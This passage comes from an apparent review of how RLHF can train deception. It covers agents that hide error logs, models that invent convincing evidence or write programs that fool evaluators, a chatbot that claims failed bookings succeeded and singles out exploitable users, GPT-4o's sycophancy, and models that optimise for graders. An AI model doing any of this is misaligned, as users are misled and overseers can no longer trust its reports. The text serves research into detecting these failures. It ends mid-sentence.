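It would also help to compare how often the agents succeed and how much the evaluator undervalues each success, instead of only the average underestimation, which is the product of the two. Comparing the size of each change would help too. Of the 4.75-point shift in the skipping agent's favour, 4.5 points come from overestimation and 0.25 from underestimation. The second label is correct by the definition, but the underestimation it refers to makes up only about 5% of the shift.

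### Training the agents

Lang and colleagues also trained agents in both examples to see whether standard RLHF would produce the policies the algebra predicts. The feedback came from a simulated evaluator that followed their model exactly. The dataset contained 28 pairs of trajectories, which is every possible pair in Example A. For each pair, the reward model received the exact probability of each choice instead of a single choice. In the first case above, for example, an evaluator with β = 1 would prefer the silent log to the visible failure 88% of the time.

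The reward model was a list of numbers, one for each state of the environment. After 113,400 training updates, the researchers calculated which policy had the highest total reward according to the list. They repeated the training 10 times for each setting and got the same policy every time. The penalty was 1 throughout.

| Setting | RLHF learned to | Optimal policy | True value lost | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
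| A: p = 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Log errors | 0.5 | Deceptive inflation |
| A: p = 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Try CUDA and log errors | Stop after drivers | 3.5 | Overjustification |
| B: p = 0.5, trust 0.9 | Skip NumPy | Use default log | 2 | Both |
| B: p = 0.5, trust 0.1 | Use verbose log | Use default log | 0.5 | Overjustification |

The agents learned the predicted policy in all four settings, and it was never the optimal one. (The researchers also tried a version of RLHF that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account, which is a possible remedy.)

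They then kept p at 0.5 and trained standard RLHF with many combinations of penalty and belief to test the thresholds. In Example A, every agent switched between hiding and logging errors at the threshold given by the formula 5/(5 + r). In Example B, the results matched the formula except in four cases, where the agent learned verbose logging although the theory predicted that it would skip NumPy.

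Lang and colleagues don't explain the four exceptions, but the form of the reward model may be responsible. State rewards can reproduce the apparent returns exactly in Example A but not in Example B. In Example B, the evaluator gives extra credit for installing Python and then going silent, but a higher reward for the Python state would also raise the score of attempts that visibly fail after it. A compromise reward would undervalue skipping NumPy and overvalue failed attempts to install it. Both errors favour trying NumPy, as do all four exceptions.

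### What a toy environment can't test

The experiment confirms that the algebra is right and that ordinary reward learning can reach the policies it describes. But it provides very little evidence about large models, because the researchers removed most of the difficulties of real training. Their evaluator had one fixed level of suspicion and gave noiseless feedback on every pair. Their agent could compare all its possible policies, so it was bound to find the one that looked best.

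A language model can learn to suppress errors only if it sometimes does so during training and evaluators then rate the result more highly. Its reward model must also predict ratings for logs that no evaluator has read. Either factor could make hiding more or less common than the thresholds suggest. Real evaluators also differ from one another, and few could say how likely they think a silent log is to hide a failure. A developer therefore can't use 5/(5 + r) to predict what a real coding agent will do.

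Emmons told Filan that researchers still needed to find out how common these failures are in practice. He suggested starting with known cases in which an AI system seems to deceive people, and checking whether the cause was this kind of training or something else.

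## What to use when the optimal policy is unknown

The installation agents had only a handful of policies to choose from, so Lang and colleagues could calculate which was best. Nobody can do that for a chatbot or a coding assistant, but the comparison doesn't need the optimal policy. Comparing the trained policy with any policy that is truly better but looks no better to the evaluators will reveal at least one of the two failures. A developer could look for such a policy in verified solutions to checkable tasks, in skilled people's work, or in the model's own behaviour before feedback training. Better-informed evaluators can help establish which policy is truly better.

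Ideally, the developer would also know the trained policy's regret, which is its shortfall in true value from the optimal policy π*:

Regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π).

When CUDA had an even chance of installing, the error-hiding agent had a true value of 3 and the optimal policy had 3.5, so the agent's regret was 0.5. Regret measures how far a policy's true value falls below the optimum, whatever the reason. An honest but incompetent agent can also have high regret, so the developer still needs to compare the evaluator's errors.

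### Tasks with checkable answers

If a program can check the result, the developer can measure true value without trusting an evaluator. For example, a script could test a CUDA installation by running a small calculation on the graphics card. If every task in a test set has a verified solution, the optimal policy completes them all.

Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 such tasks, and evaluators who see only its logs accept those 70 and 15 of the failures. The same evaluators accept only 80 of the verified solutions, because some correct installations leave unconvincing logs. The verified solutions are better (100 correct against 70) but look slightly worse (80 accepted against 85), so they are a valid reference. The evaluators overestimate the agent on 15 tasks and the verified solutions on none, and this difference is deceptive inflation. This test is the closest a developer can get to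 the full comparison.

However, the check can be too narrow. The CUDA script would pass an agent that had broken some other program along the way. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out that the true reward requires a complete and sound process as well as the correct final answer, but a reward for matching the answer omits the process. A model may reach the right answer through a loophole and then write plausible but fabricated reasoning that hides it. Reading the reasoning won't expose this, so the paper measures the model's reasoning effort instead.

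A larger limitation is that checkable tasks may not represent tasks that can't be checked. An agent that reports honestly when a script can catch a lie might behave differently when writing a market analysis. Writing the tasks, tests and solutions also takes a lot of work, although the developer can reuse them with little effort until they leak into training data.

### Better-informed evaluators

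When no program can check the result, the developer can give some evaluators complete logs, more time or better tools, and treat their ratings as the true value. When the error-hiding agent had an even chance of success, ordinary evaluators valued it at 4.5. Evaluators who saw the hidden messages would value it at 3, so the ordinary evaluators overestimated it by 1.5. Karwowski and colleagues note that expert judgement could also supply the angle between proxy and true reward that their stopping rule needs. Full observations take more resources than partial ones, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few full observations with many partial ones.

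Experts can only rate the behaviour they see, so a developer couldn't learn from a rating of 3 that 3.5 was possible. But an expert who reads the commands could correct them. Removing the instruction that discards error messages gives a policy whose true and apparent values are both 3.5. This policy is better than the agent's but looks worse. The developer can use it as a reference even if the expert doesn't know whether it is optimal.

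This approach misses whatever the experts also misjudge, and every judgement is expensive. The cost rises as agents take on longer jobs, because there is more work for someone to read.

### Human performance

A developer could instead ask skilled people to do the same tasks. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) based two of its reference policies on human behaviour. One imitated a standard model of how people drive, and the other learned partly from the strategies governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic.

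Human work is a good reference if people do the task better than the trained system. It reveals less about a system that outperforms them, because such a system could hide many of its failures and still achieve a higher true value than people do. People also work for approval, so a contractor may skip a test and not mention it. Comparing an AI system with that contractor would make the same omission look normal. The developer must also pay for the human work, which may take hours per task.

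### The model before feedback training

The easiest policy to obtain is the one that training started from, because the developer already has it and can generate as many outputs from it as needed. Laidlaw and colleagues use such a base policy to define reward hacking, their term for doing well on a proxy at the expense of the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies. Training on the negative of the true reward would do harm, for example, but nobody would call it reward hacking. They also wanted a threshold for how bad the result must be. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, calls two rewards hackable if switching between some pair of policies raises the return on one and lowers it on the other. Laidlaw and colleagues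 consider this too strict, because a proxy counts as unhackable only if it is a rescaled version of the true reward.

Their own definition has two parts:

- A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces.
- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true value than the base policy.

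In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is a short average journey time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate well when everyone drives normally. But a car trained on the proxy learned to block the slip road by stopping on it, which let motorway traffic flow freely. Average speed rose, but the drivers behind the car waited indefinitely.

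To see how the correlation breaks down, suppose a chatbot can give three kinds of answer, and the proxy is how good each looks to the evaluator.

| Answer | Share of base policy's answers | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 49.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Useless | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Convincing fabrication | 1% | −1 | 2 |

Although the correlation between the two returns is high, at 0.83, the policy with the highest apparent value always fabricates, which lowers the true value from 0.485 to −1. If the base policy fabricated only once in a million answers, the correlation would be 0.99998 and the policy with the highest apparent value would be the same. The correlation depends on what the base policy usually does, but optimisation can select behaviour that is very rare under the base policy.

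### A bound on the harm

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy can't do much harm if it stays close enough to the base policy. They measure closeness with occupancy measures, the frequencies of situations and actions that Karwowski and colleagues used for their stopping rule. For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, comparing occupancy measures amounts to comparing how often each policy gives each answer. Write μ for the occupancy measure of the trained policy π and μ₀ for that of the base policy π₀. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence between them is

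χ² = average of (μ/μ₀ − 1), over what the trained policy does.

The theorem states that

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) × {[J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(π₀)]/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)},

where σ and σ_proxy are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The theorem applies only if the trained policy never does anything that the base policy would never do.

To see why it holds, we can measure both rewards in standard deviations from their base-policy averages and write the proxy as r times the true reward plus a remainder, which has variance 1 − r² under the base policy. Changing the policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its base-policy standard deviation times √χ², so the remainder can account for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of the proxy gain. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

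This suggests training the policy to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²).

For the chatbot, λ is about 0.29. A policy that always fabricates has a χ² divergence of 99, so it scores 2 − 2.84 = −0.84. One that always gives sound answers has a divergence of about 1 and scores 0.71. The penalty therefore prevents optimisation from choosing a policy that always fabricates. But the highest-scoring policy still fabricates 5.6% of the time and gives sound answers the other 94.4%. Its true value is 0.89, well above the base policy's 0.485, but it fabricates more than five times as often.

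The χ² divergence penalises rare behaviour much more than the KL divergence does. The heavy-tailed policy described earlier, which earned a huge reward once in 100,000 outputs, has a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 but a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

The bound protects against harm but doesn't guarantee any benefit. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound never guarantees an improvement above zero. Choosing λ also requires an estimate of the correlation r, which evaluators' mistakes can distort. If the chatbot's developer treated ordinary evaluators' ratings as the truth, the correlation would appear to be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

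### Why single actions are the wrong thing to compare

Standard RLHF penalises changes in the model's choice of action. For a chatbot that gives single answers, this is equivalent to penalising changes in occupancy, but in longer tasks small changes can accumulate. Suppose the base policy makes an irreversible mistake with probability 0.01% at each step, and the trained policy does so with probability 0.1%. The KL divergence between their choices is only about 0.0014 per step, but over 1,000 steps the chance of the mistake rises from about 10% to 63%.

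Laidlaw and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation of diabetes treatment, where the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin. A policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. They prove that a very general class of penalties on action choices, including the KL penalty, cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward. This matters most for agents that use tools over many steps, because their actions change the situations they face later.

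### What happened in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies in five environments. Two were traffic and glucose control. The third was a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns. The fourth was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy rewarded the robot for standing in the sprinkler, which made all the tomatoes appear watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the "true" reward. The table gives median true rewards from five runs (traffic and glucose in thousands), using the penalty strength that worked best.

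| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

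Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its base policy. Policies trained with the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in every case and did better than those trained with the usual KL penalty, although the difference in RLHF was small. These results are somewhat optimistic, since a developer who can't see the true reward can't use it to choose the best penalty strength.

The last column comes closest to an optimal policy, but it isn't a reliable optimum. In the tomato environment, the χ² policy beat the policy trained on the true reward. The RLHF entry is missing because a policy could also hack the larger reward model, which stood in for the true reward. Even that model therefore couldn't provide a trustworthy best policy for language models.

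### Worse than before, or worse than the best possible?

Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether optimisation left people worse off than the base policy would have, while Lang and colleagues use the optimal policy for that comparison. A policy worse than the base policy is always worse than the optimal one, but a suboptimal policy can still be better than the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² policy improved on the base policy, so it wasn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but it achieved only 11% of the improvement that training on the true reward did.

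The chatbot is much better after training with the χ² penalty, but it still exhibits deceptive inflation relative to the optimal policy. Its fabrications, each overrated by 3, give it an overestimation error of 0.17, whereas the optimal policy always gives sound answers and so has an error of 0. To the evaluator, the trained chatbot looks worth 1.06 and the optimal policy looks worth 1.

The developer could also have used the base policy as the reference for the evaluator's errors. That comparison would have revealed the inflation here, but only because the base policy's overestimation error happened to be low, at 0.03. If the base policy had fabricated 10% of the time, its overestimation error would have been 0.3 and the trained chatbot would have passed the comparison, just as the error-hiding installer did when compared with an agent that hid even more.

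The base policy is guaranteed to work as a reference only if training has reduced true value without reducing apparent value. So this simple comparison reliably finds cases where training did net harm, but it may miss the more common ones where the model became both more useful and more misleading.

The same limit applies to guarantees about repaired rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* weakens the strict definition of hackability by considering only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores best on the repaired reward. Under its result, the repaired reward isn't hackable relative to that pair, so switching from the reference policy to the other would be safe, but a much better policy might still exist.

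### Why an accurate reward model can leave high regret

A developer cannot infer low regret from a reward model's accuracy on the base policy's answers. Suppose the chatbot's base policy fabricates once in a million answers, and the reward model overrates fabrications by 3. The reward model's average squared error on those answers is only 0.000009. But a policy that fully optimises this reward model has a regret of 2, because it always fabricates (−1) when it could always have given sound answers (1).

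A bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) separates the reward model's error on its training data from a coefficient that multiplies the effect of that error. The coefficient grows as the policy moves away from the training data. Testing the reward model on more data of the same kind measures only the error, not the coefficient.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds regret by the reward model's largest error about the difference between any two answers. As in the proof of Lang and colleagues' theorem, the optimal policy can't score higher than the trained one under the reward model, so any true advantage it has must come from the reward model's errors. In the chatbot example, the reward model puts a fabrication 1 point above a sound answer when it should be 2 points below. The error is 3, so regret can be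 at most 3. However, the largest error may involve an answer that no one has sampled.

Researchers have therefore begun to judge reward models by the policies they produce. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the true reward of the resulting policy instead of the reward model's prediction error. This is a better test, but developers can run it only when they have another source for the true reward, such as a script or an expert.

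### Estimating regret without the optimum

Some methods limit regret without identifying the best policy. Karwowski and colleagues prove one such limit for a policy that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If both rewards are scaled to length 1 and their directions differ by an angle θ, then

regret ≤ D − m cos θ,

where D is the greatest distance between any two policies' occupancy measures and m is the distance training has moved. With D = 10, m = 6 and θ = 60°, regret is at most 7. That rules out very little, since no two policies could differ in true value by more than 10 anyway.

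Collecting feedback repeatedly gives a more encouraging result. *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) studies training that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's own answers, including unfamiliar ones. Under a simple linear model of reward, total regret over T rounds grows at most roughly as √T, so the limit on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples. But this assumes that preferences reflect the true reward, so it doesn't help with evaluators' consistent mistakes.

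Another approach is to consider several rewards that might be the true one. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a policy with the best policy under each plausible reward. Suppose the best policy is worth 10 under one reward and 2 under another. A cautious policy is worth 1 under both, while a bolder one is worth 9 under the first and 0 under the second. The cautious policy has the better worst-case value (1 against 0), but its regret, the gap between its value and the best policy's, could be 9, while the bolder policy's is at most 2. Regret is the fairer standard because it doesn't penalise a policy for a situation in which no policy could do well. This approach still relies on the true reward being among the plausible ones.

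Looking at the worst case also exposes rare failures that an average would hide. Suppose a proxy and the true goal call for different behaviour in one training situation out of 1,000, and a policy that follows the proxy loses 1 point there. Its average loss is 0.001, which may be too small for training to correct, but its worst-case regret is 1. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally that a policy can pursue the wrong goal in new situations if it approximately maximises average value, but not if it approximately minimises the worst expected regret.

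For language models, building a better reference policy may be more practical than estimating regret. *IR³* (2026) splits a learned reward into a clean part and a part that rewards exploits, then samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score high on the clean part and low on the exploit part. The paper uses these answers to repair the model, but they could also serve as the reference, since they show what the same model can do without the known exploits. An exploit that ended up in the clean part would also contaminate the reference.

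### Combining the substitutes

Most developers will need one substitute to supply the reference policy and another to estimate true value. They can start by having informed evaluators rate outputs from the model before and after feedback training. If training made the model worse, the earlier version is a valid reference. If training improved it, the developer needs a stronger reference, such as expert corrections or verified solutions.

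| Substitute | What it detects | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified solutions | False success, and the shortfall from the best result | Faults outside the check, and behaviour on uncheckable tasks | Writing tasks, tests and solutions |
| Better-informed evaluators | Errors that ordinary evaluators make | Errors the experts share, and better policies nobody has shown them | Expert time for every judgement |
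| Human performance | Work that looks as good as a skilled person's but is worse | Misleading behaviour that people share, or that comes with better-than-human results | Paying people to do the tasks |
| Model before feedback training | Net harm from training | Misleading behaviour in a model that has improved overall | Little for the outputs, more for judging their true value |

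## Testing for it with human evaluators and users

A developer who has a reference policy and a source of true value can test whether people's mistakes favour the trained policy. The test needs tasks whose correct results the developer knows, and evaluators with about as much time and information as the people who rate the system in practice. The developer should choose the reference policy before seeing the results, and record whether people approve of each result separately from whether it is correct.

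### Counting the errors

In a test where each answer is right or wrong, J is the share of answers that are right and J_obs is the share that evaluators accept. E+ is the share that are wrong but accepted, and E− is the share that are right but rejected.

The false positive rate, which is the proportion of wrong answers that evaluators accept, is also useful to know. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong before training, and evaluators accept 20 of those wrong answers. After training, it gets 20 wrong, and they accept 14. E+ has fallen from 0.20 to 0.14, so the trained model doesn't exhibit deceptive inflation relative to the earlier one. But the false positive rate has risen from 40% to 70%, so evaluators now catch a smaller share of the model's mistakes. A developer should report both figures.

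The remaining mistakes may also be on harder questions, where anyone would struggle to spot an error. Comparing false positive rates only on questions that both models get wrong removes much of this problem.

These tests need a lot of data to detect small differences between policies. If evaluators accept 40% of one policy's wrong answers and 60% of the other's, with 100 wrong answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the 20-point difference, but too large to detect a 5-point difference reliably. To make 5 points equal to two standard errors, the developer would need about 770 wrong answers from each policy, and more if a few evaluators make most of the judgements.

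### Evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran a test of this kind on models with 7 billion parameters. In the reading comprehension task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of an average of 34 automatic checks, called unit tests.

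The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students who knew Python, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements. Each task had 250 questions. The reference was the model before RLHF, and the evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer. They gave their confidence that the answer was right, and only confidence above 50% counted as approval.

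The researchers trained one reading model on a general reward, learned from a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and another on a specific reward, learned from people's judgements of this kind of answer. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated human checkers. Because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

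| | Reading, general reward | Reading, specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF.

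Wen and colleagues don't report E+ and E−, but we can estimate how they changed. The share of wrong judgements is E+ + E−, and approval is J + E+ − E−. Adding the two gives J + 2E+, so if J stayed the same, E+ rose by half the combined increase in wrong judgements and approval. That is about 8 points for reading with the general reward, 11 with the specific reward and 14 for programming. The evaluators therefore overestimated the trained models more, as well as approving of them more, so all three models exhibit deceptive inflation relative to the models before RLHF, by Lang and colleagues' definition. With the specific reward, E− also rose by about 5 points, so evaluators rejected more correct answers.

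A further experiment comes closer to a comparison with the optimal policy. The researchers trained models on correctness itself and had people evaluate them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than under ordinary RLHF. Training had not rewarded the reading model for good arguments, and evaluators often found its arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, so their approval did not fully reflect the gain in correctness.

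The evaluators' comments help explain their mistakes. Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. Before RLHF, wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, they could pass all of the evaluator's tests, and they were also harder to read. In one example, a program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The pre-RLHF model's program, which evaluators could easily fault, passed 58.3%.

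The evaluators hadn't become careless. They used the full three minutes to check both models' answers to reading questions, and spent slightly longer checking programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds instead of 540).

The size of the effect probably depends on the time limit, which the researchers didn't vary. Nobody can read several thousand words carefully in three minutes. The people whose judgements shaped the specific reward had no time limit, so the test doesn't show that they would have made the same mistakes. The programming result also comes from only ten evaluators. Nine of them made more errors after RLHF, but the p-value was 0.049, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

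The models in this study are now outdated, but its design is still sound. A 2025 shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues later found a similar gap between approval and true value among people who acted on a chatbot's advice instead of grading its answers.

### Users who reward the wrong answers

Paid evaluators usually rate answers to other people's questions, while users rate answers to their own, and a user's conversation can reveal what kind of answer they will reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a chatbot might learn from users' conversations and ratings. Language models played all the users, so the results show the effects of training on a certain kind of feedback, but not how often real people give it.

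The researchers repeatedly trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in four settings, using about 128,000 opening prompts. In one setting, the user asks for a flight or other booking, but the booking tool returns an error that only the chatbot can see. The chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In the other three, it learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, to agree with political opinions however extreme, and to leave out the risks of something harmful a user was considering.

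The reference was again the model before training, which almost always behaved well except in the last of these settings. The false bookings are a clear case of overestimation, because the user believes they have a ticket. The political flattery is evidence only of more approval, because a user who hears their own opinion repeated may know what the chatbot has done and like it anyway. In that case, showing them more of its behaviour wouldn't change the rating.

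In the drugs-and-theft setting, the researchers then made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement. Even when just 2% were willing, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

An ordinary test could easily miss this. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none of the vulnerable users, and would otherwise probably see only a few. Average approval and harm would hardly change. It would be better to recruit enough people from each group that might respond differently, and to report each group's results separately.

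Williams and colleagues found that scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, even in models trained entirely on exploitable users. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were the same as before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores but hardly reduced the harmful behaviour. When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, which would have reassured a reviewer who trusted that reasoning.

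The researchers didn't test this on real people, because repeated deployment would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They also admitted that their simulation of users who try something harmful and then enjoy it was unrealistic. But five months after they published, OpenAI provided a milder example by training a model on real users' ratings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

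The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated the effects, so we can't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

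Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process had no test for sycophancy either. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' impressions and released the model.

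The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the training. It measured apparent value, which had risen relative to the previous version. OpenAI had no measure of true value to compare with this, so we know that approval rose but not whether users were mistaken about what they were getting. The expert testers were the closest to better-informed evaluators. They knew OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, but nobody had given them cases in which a good adviser would disagree with the user.

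In an earlier statement, which Willison quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer A/B test would have exposed the problem only if users had tired of the flattery.

### Advice that people prefer

OpenAI lacked a set of questions on which agreeing with the user would be wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on such questions, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It used another language model to classify the answers and measured how often each model endorsed something the user had done or was planning to do.

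On 3,027 general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models did so "48% more", which appears to mean 48 percentage points more, or about 87% of the time. These rates count only answers that clearly endorsed the action or clearly declined to endorse it, which for a typical model was only about 885 of the 3,027.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models still took the poster's side 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one poster who left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. In the top reply, a human pointed out that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".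 The third set contained 6,560 statements describing deception, illegal acts and other harmful behaviour, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

The researchers then tested the effect of such answers on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up to do one or the other. The table shows the estimated effect of the endorsing reply compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

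| | Imagined quarrel, reply's style varied | Imagined quarrel, reply's supposed author varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise, and said they were more likely to return to the same source for advice. Telling them that the reply came from an AI system instead of a person made them trust it less, but did not significantly change its effect on their judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

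In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues complained that research on sycophancy didn't evaluate how people perceive it. These experiments do evaluate this, and they give good reason to expect training on user ratings to favour endorsement. But they don't show that training caused the models' behaviour, because Cheng and colleagues compared finished models with people, not with the same models before feedback training.

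The evidence for overestimation is strongest for the imagined quarrels. Participants became surer that they were right when the community had judged them wrong, and they rated the advice that misled them more highly. The real quarrels had no community verdict to check against, and some participants may have been right. In that experiment, approval rose and beliefs changed, but we can't tell how much of the change was an error.

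None of the experiments included a neutral reply for comparison, because people tended to take neutral replies as endorsement. Some of the difference may therefore be due to criticism making people more apologetic than they would have been without advice, so it is hard to say how much effect sycophancy had by itself.

### Whether human consensus is a sound reference

The forum's verdicts come from strangers who have read only one side of a quarrel. The 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* says that its human answers, taken from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, probably reflect American norms. The researchers were trying to measure how common endorsement is, not to define the ideal answer. The published version adds that the results held up when online workers judged the posts instead, which addresses the concern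 about Reddit's culture better than the concern about American norms.

Comparing one adviser with a vote also exaggerates the gap. Suppose each member of the community has an 80% chance of condemning a certain poster. The community's verdict would almost always go against the poster, giving a human endorsement rate of 0%, but 20% of individual advisers would still side with the poster. The models' rate of 51% would be too high by either standard, but the gap would be 31 points when measured against individual advisers and 51 points when measured against the vote.

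Because the community had condemned everyone in this set of posts, a chatbot that condemned every user would get a perfect score. Training a chatbot to do well on this test could make it needlessly harsh. The test set should also include quarrels in which the user was right, so that it can detect unwarranted criticism as well as unwarranted approval.

Meng's letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) accepted that optimising for user satisfaction may push models towards agreement, but raised questions about the study's methods. Simanaitis (2026), who quotes part of the letter, reports that one question was about using highly rated comments and expert responses as baselines. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is perfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider,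 and they expect different amounts of agreement from each.

This is a fair objection, but it matters more for the general requests than for the quarrels. An adviser who endorses 87% of people's plans might be too agreeable, or might just be helping people whose plans are mostly fine, and we can't tell which from a human rate of 39%. Taking someone's side in half the cases where almost everyone else thinks they behaved badly is much harder to defend. Developers can use human consensus to detect excessive agreement in clear cases, but not to work out how often the best adviser would agree. For that, they would need to know what happened after people took the advice, which is the idea behind collecting feedback in hindsight.

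### When the grader is a program

In much recent training, a program called a grader, not a person, scores the model's work, for example by checking whether its code passes a set of tests. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) studied whether this training makes a model do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Their results matter for designing tests with people, because a model that adjusts to its grader may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The results aren't evidence about human feedback, however.

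A model that optimises for the grader's approval and one that optimises for the user's behave identically as long as the grader and the user want the same thing. To tell which kind a model was, the researchers made two copies of it and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents for one copy implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If each copy writes code in the style its documents implied the grader preferred, the model is optimising for the grader's approval over the user's.

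The size of the effect is

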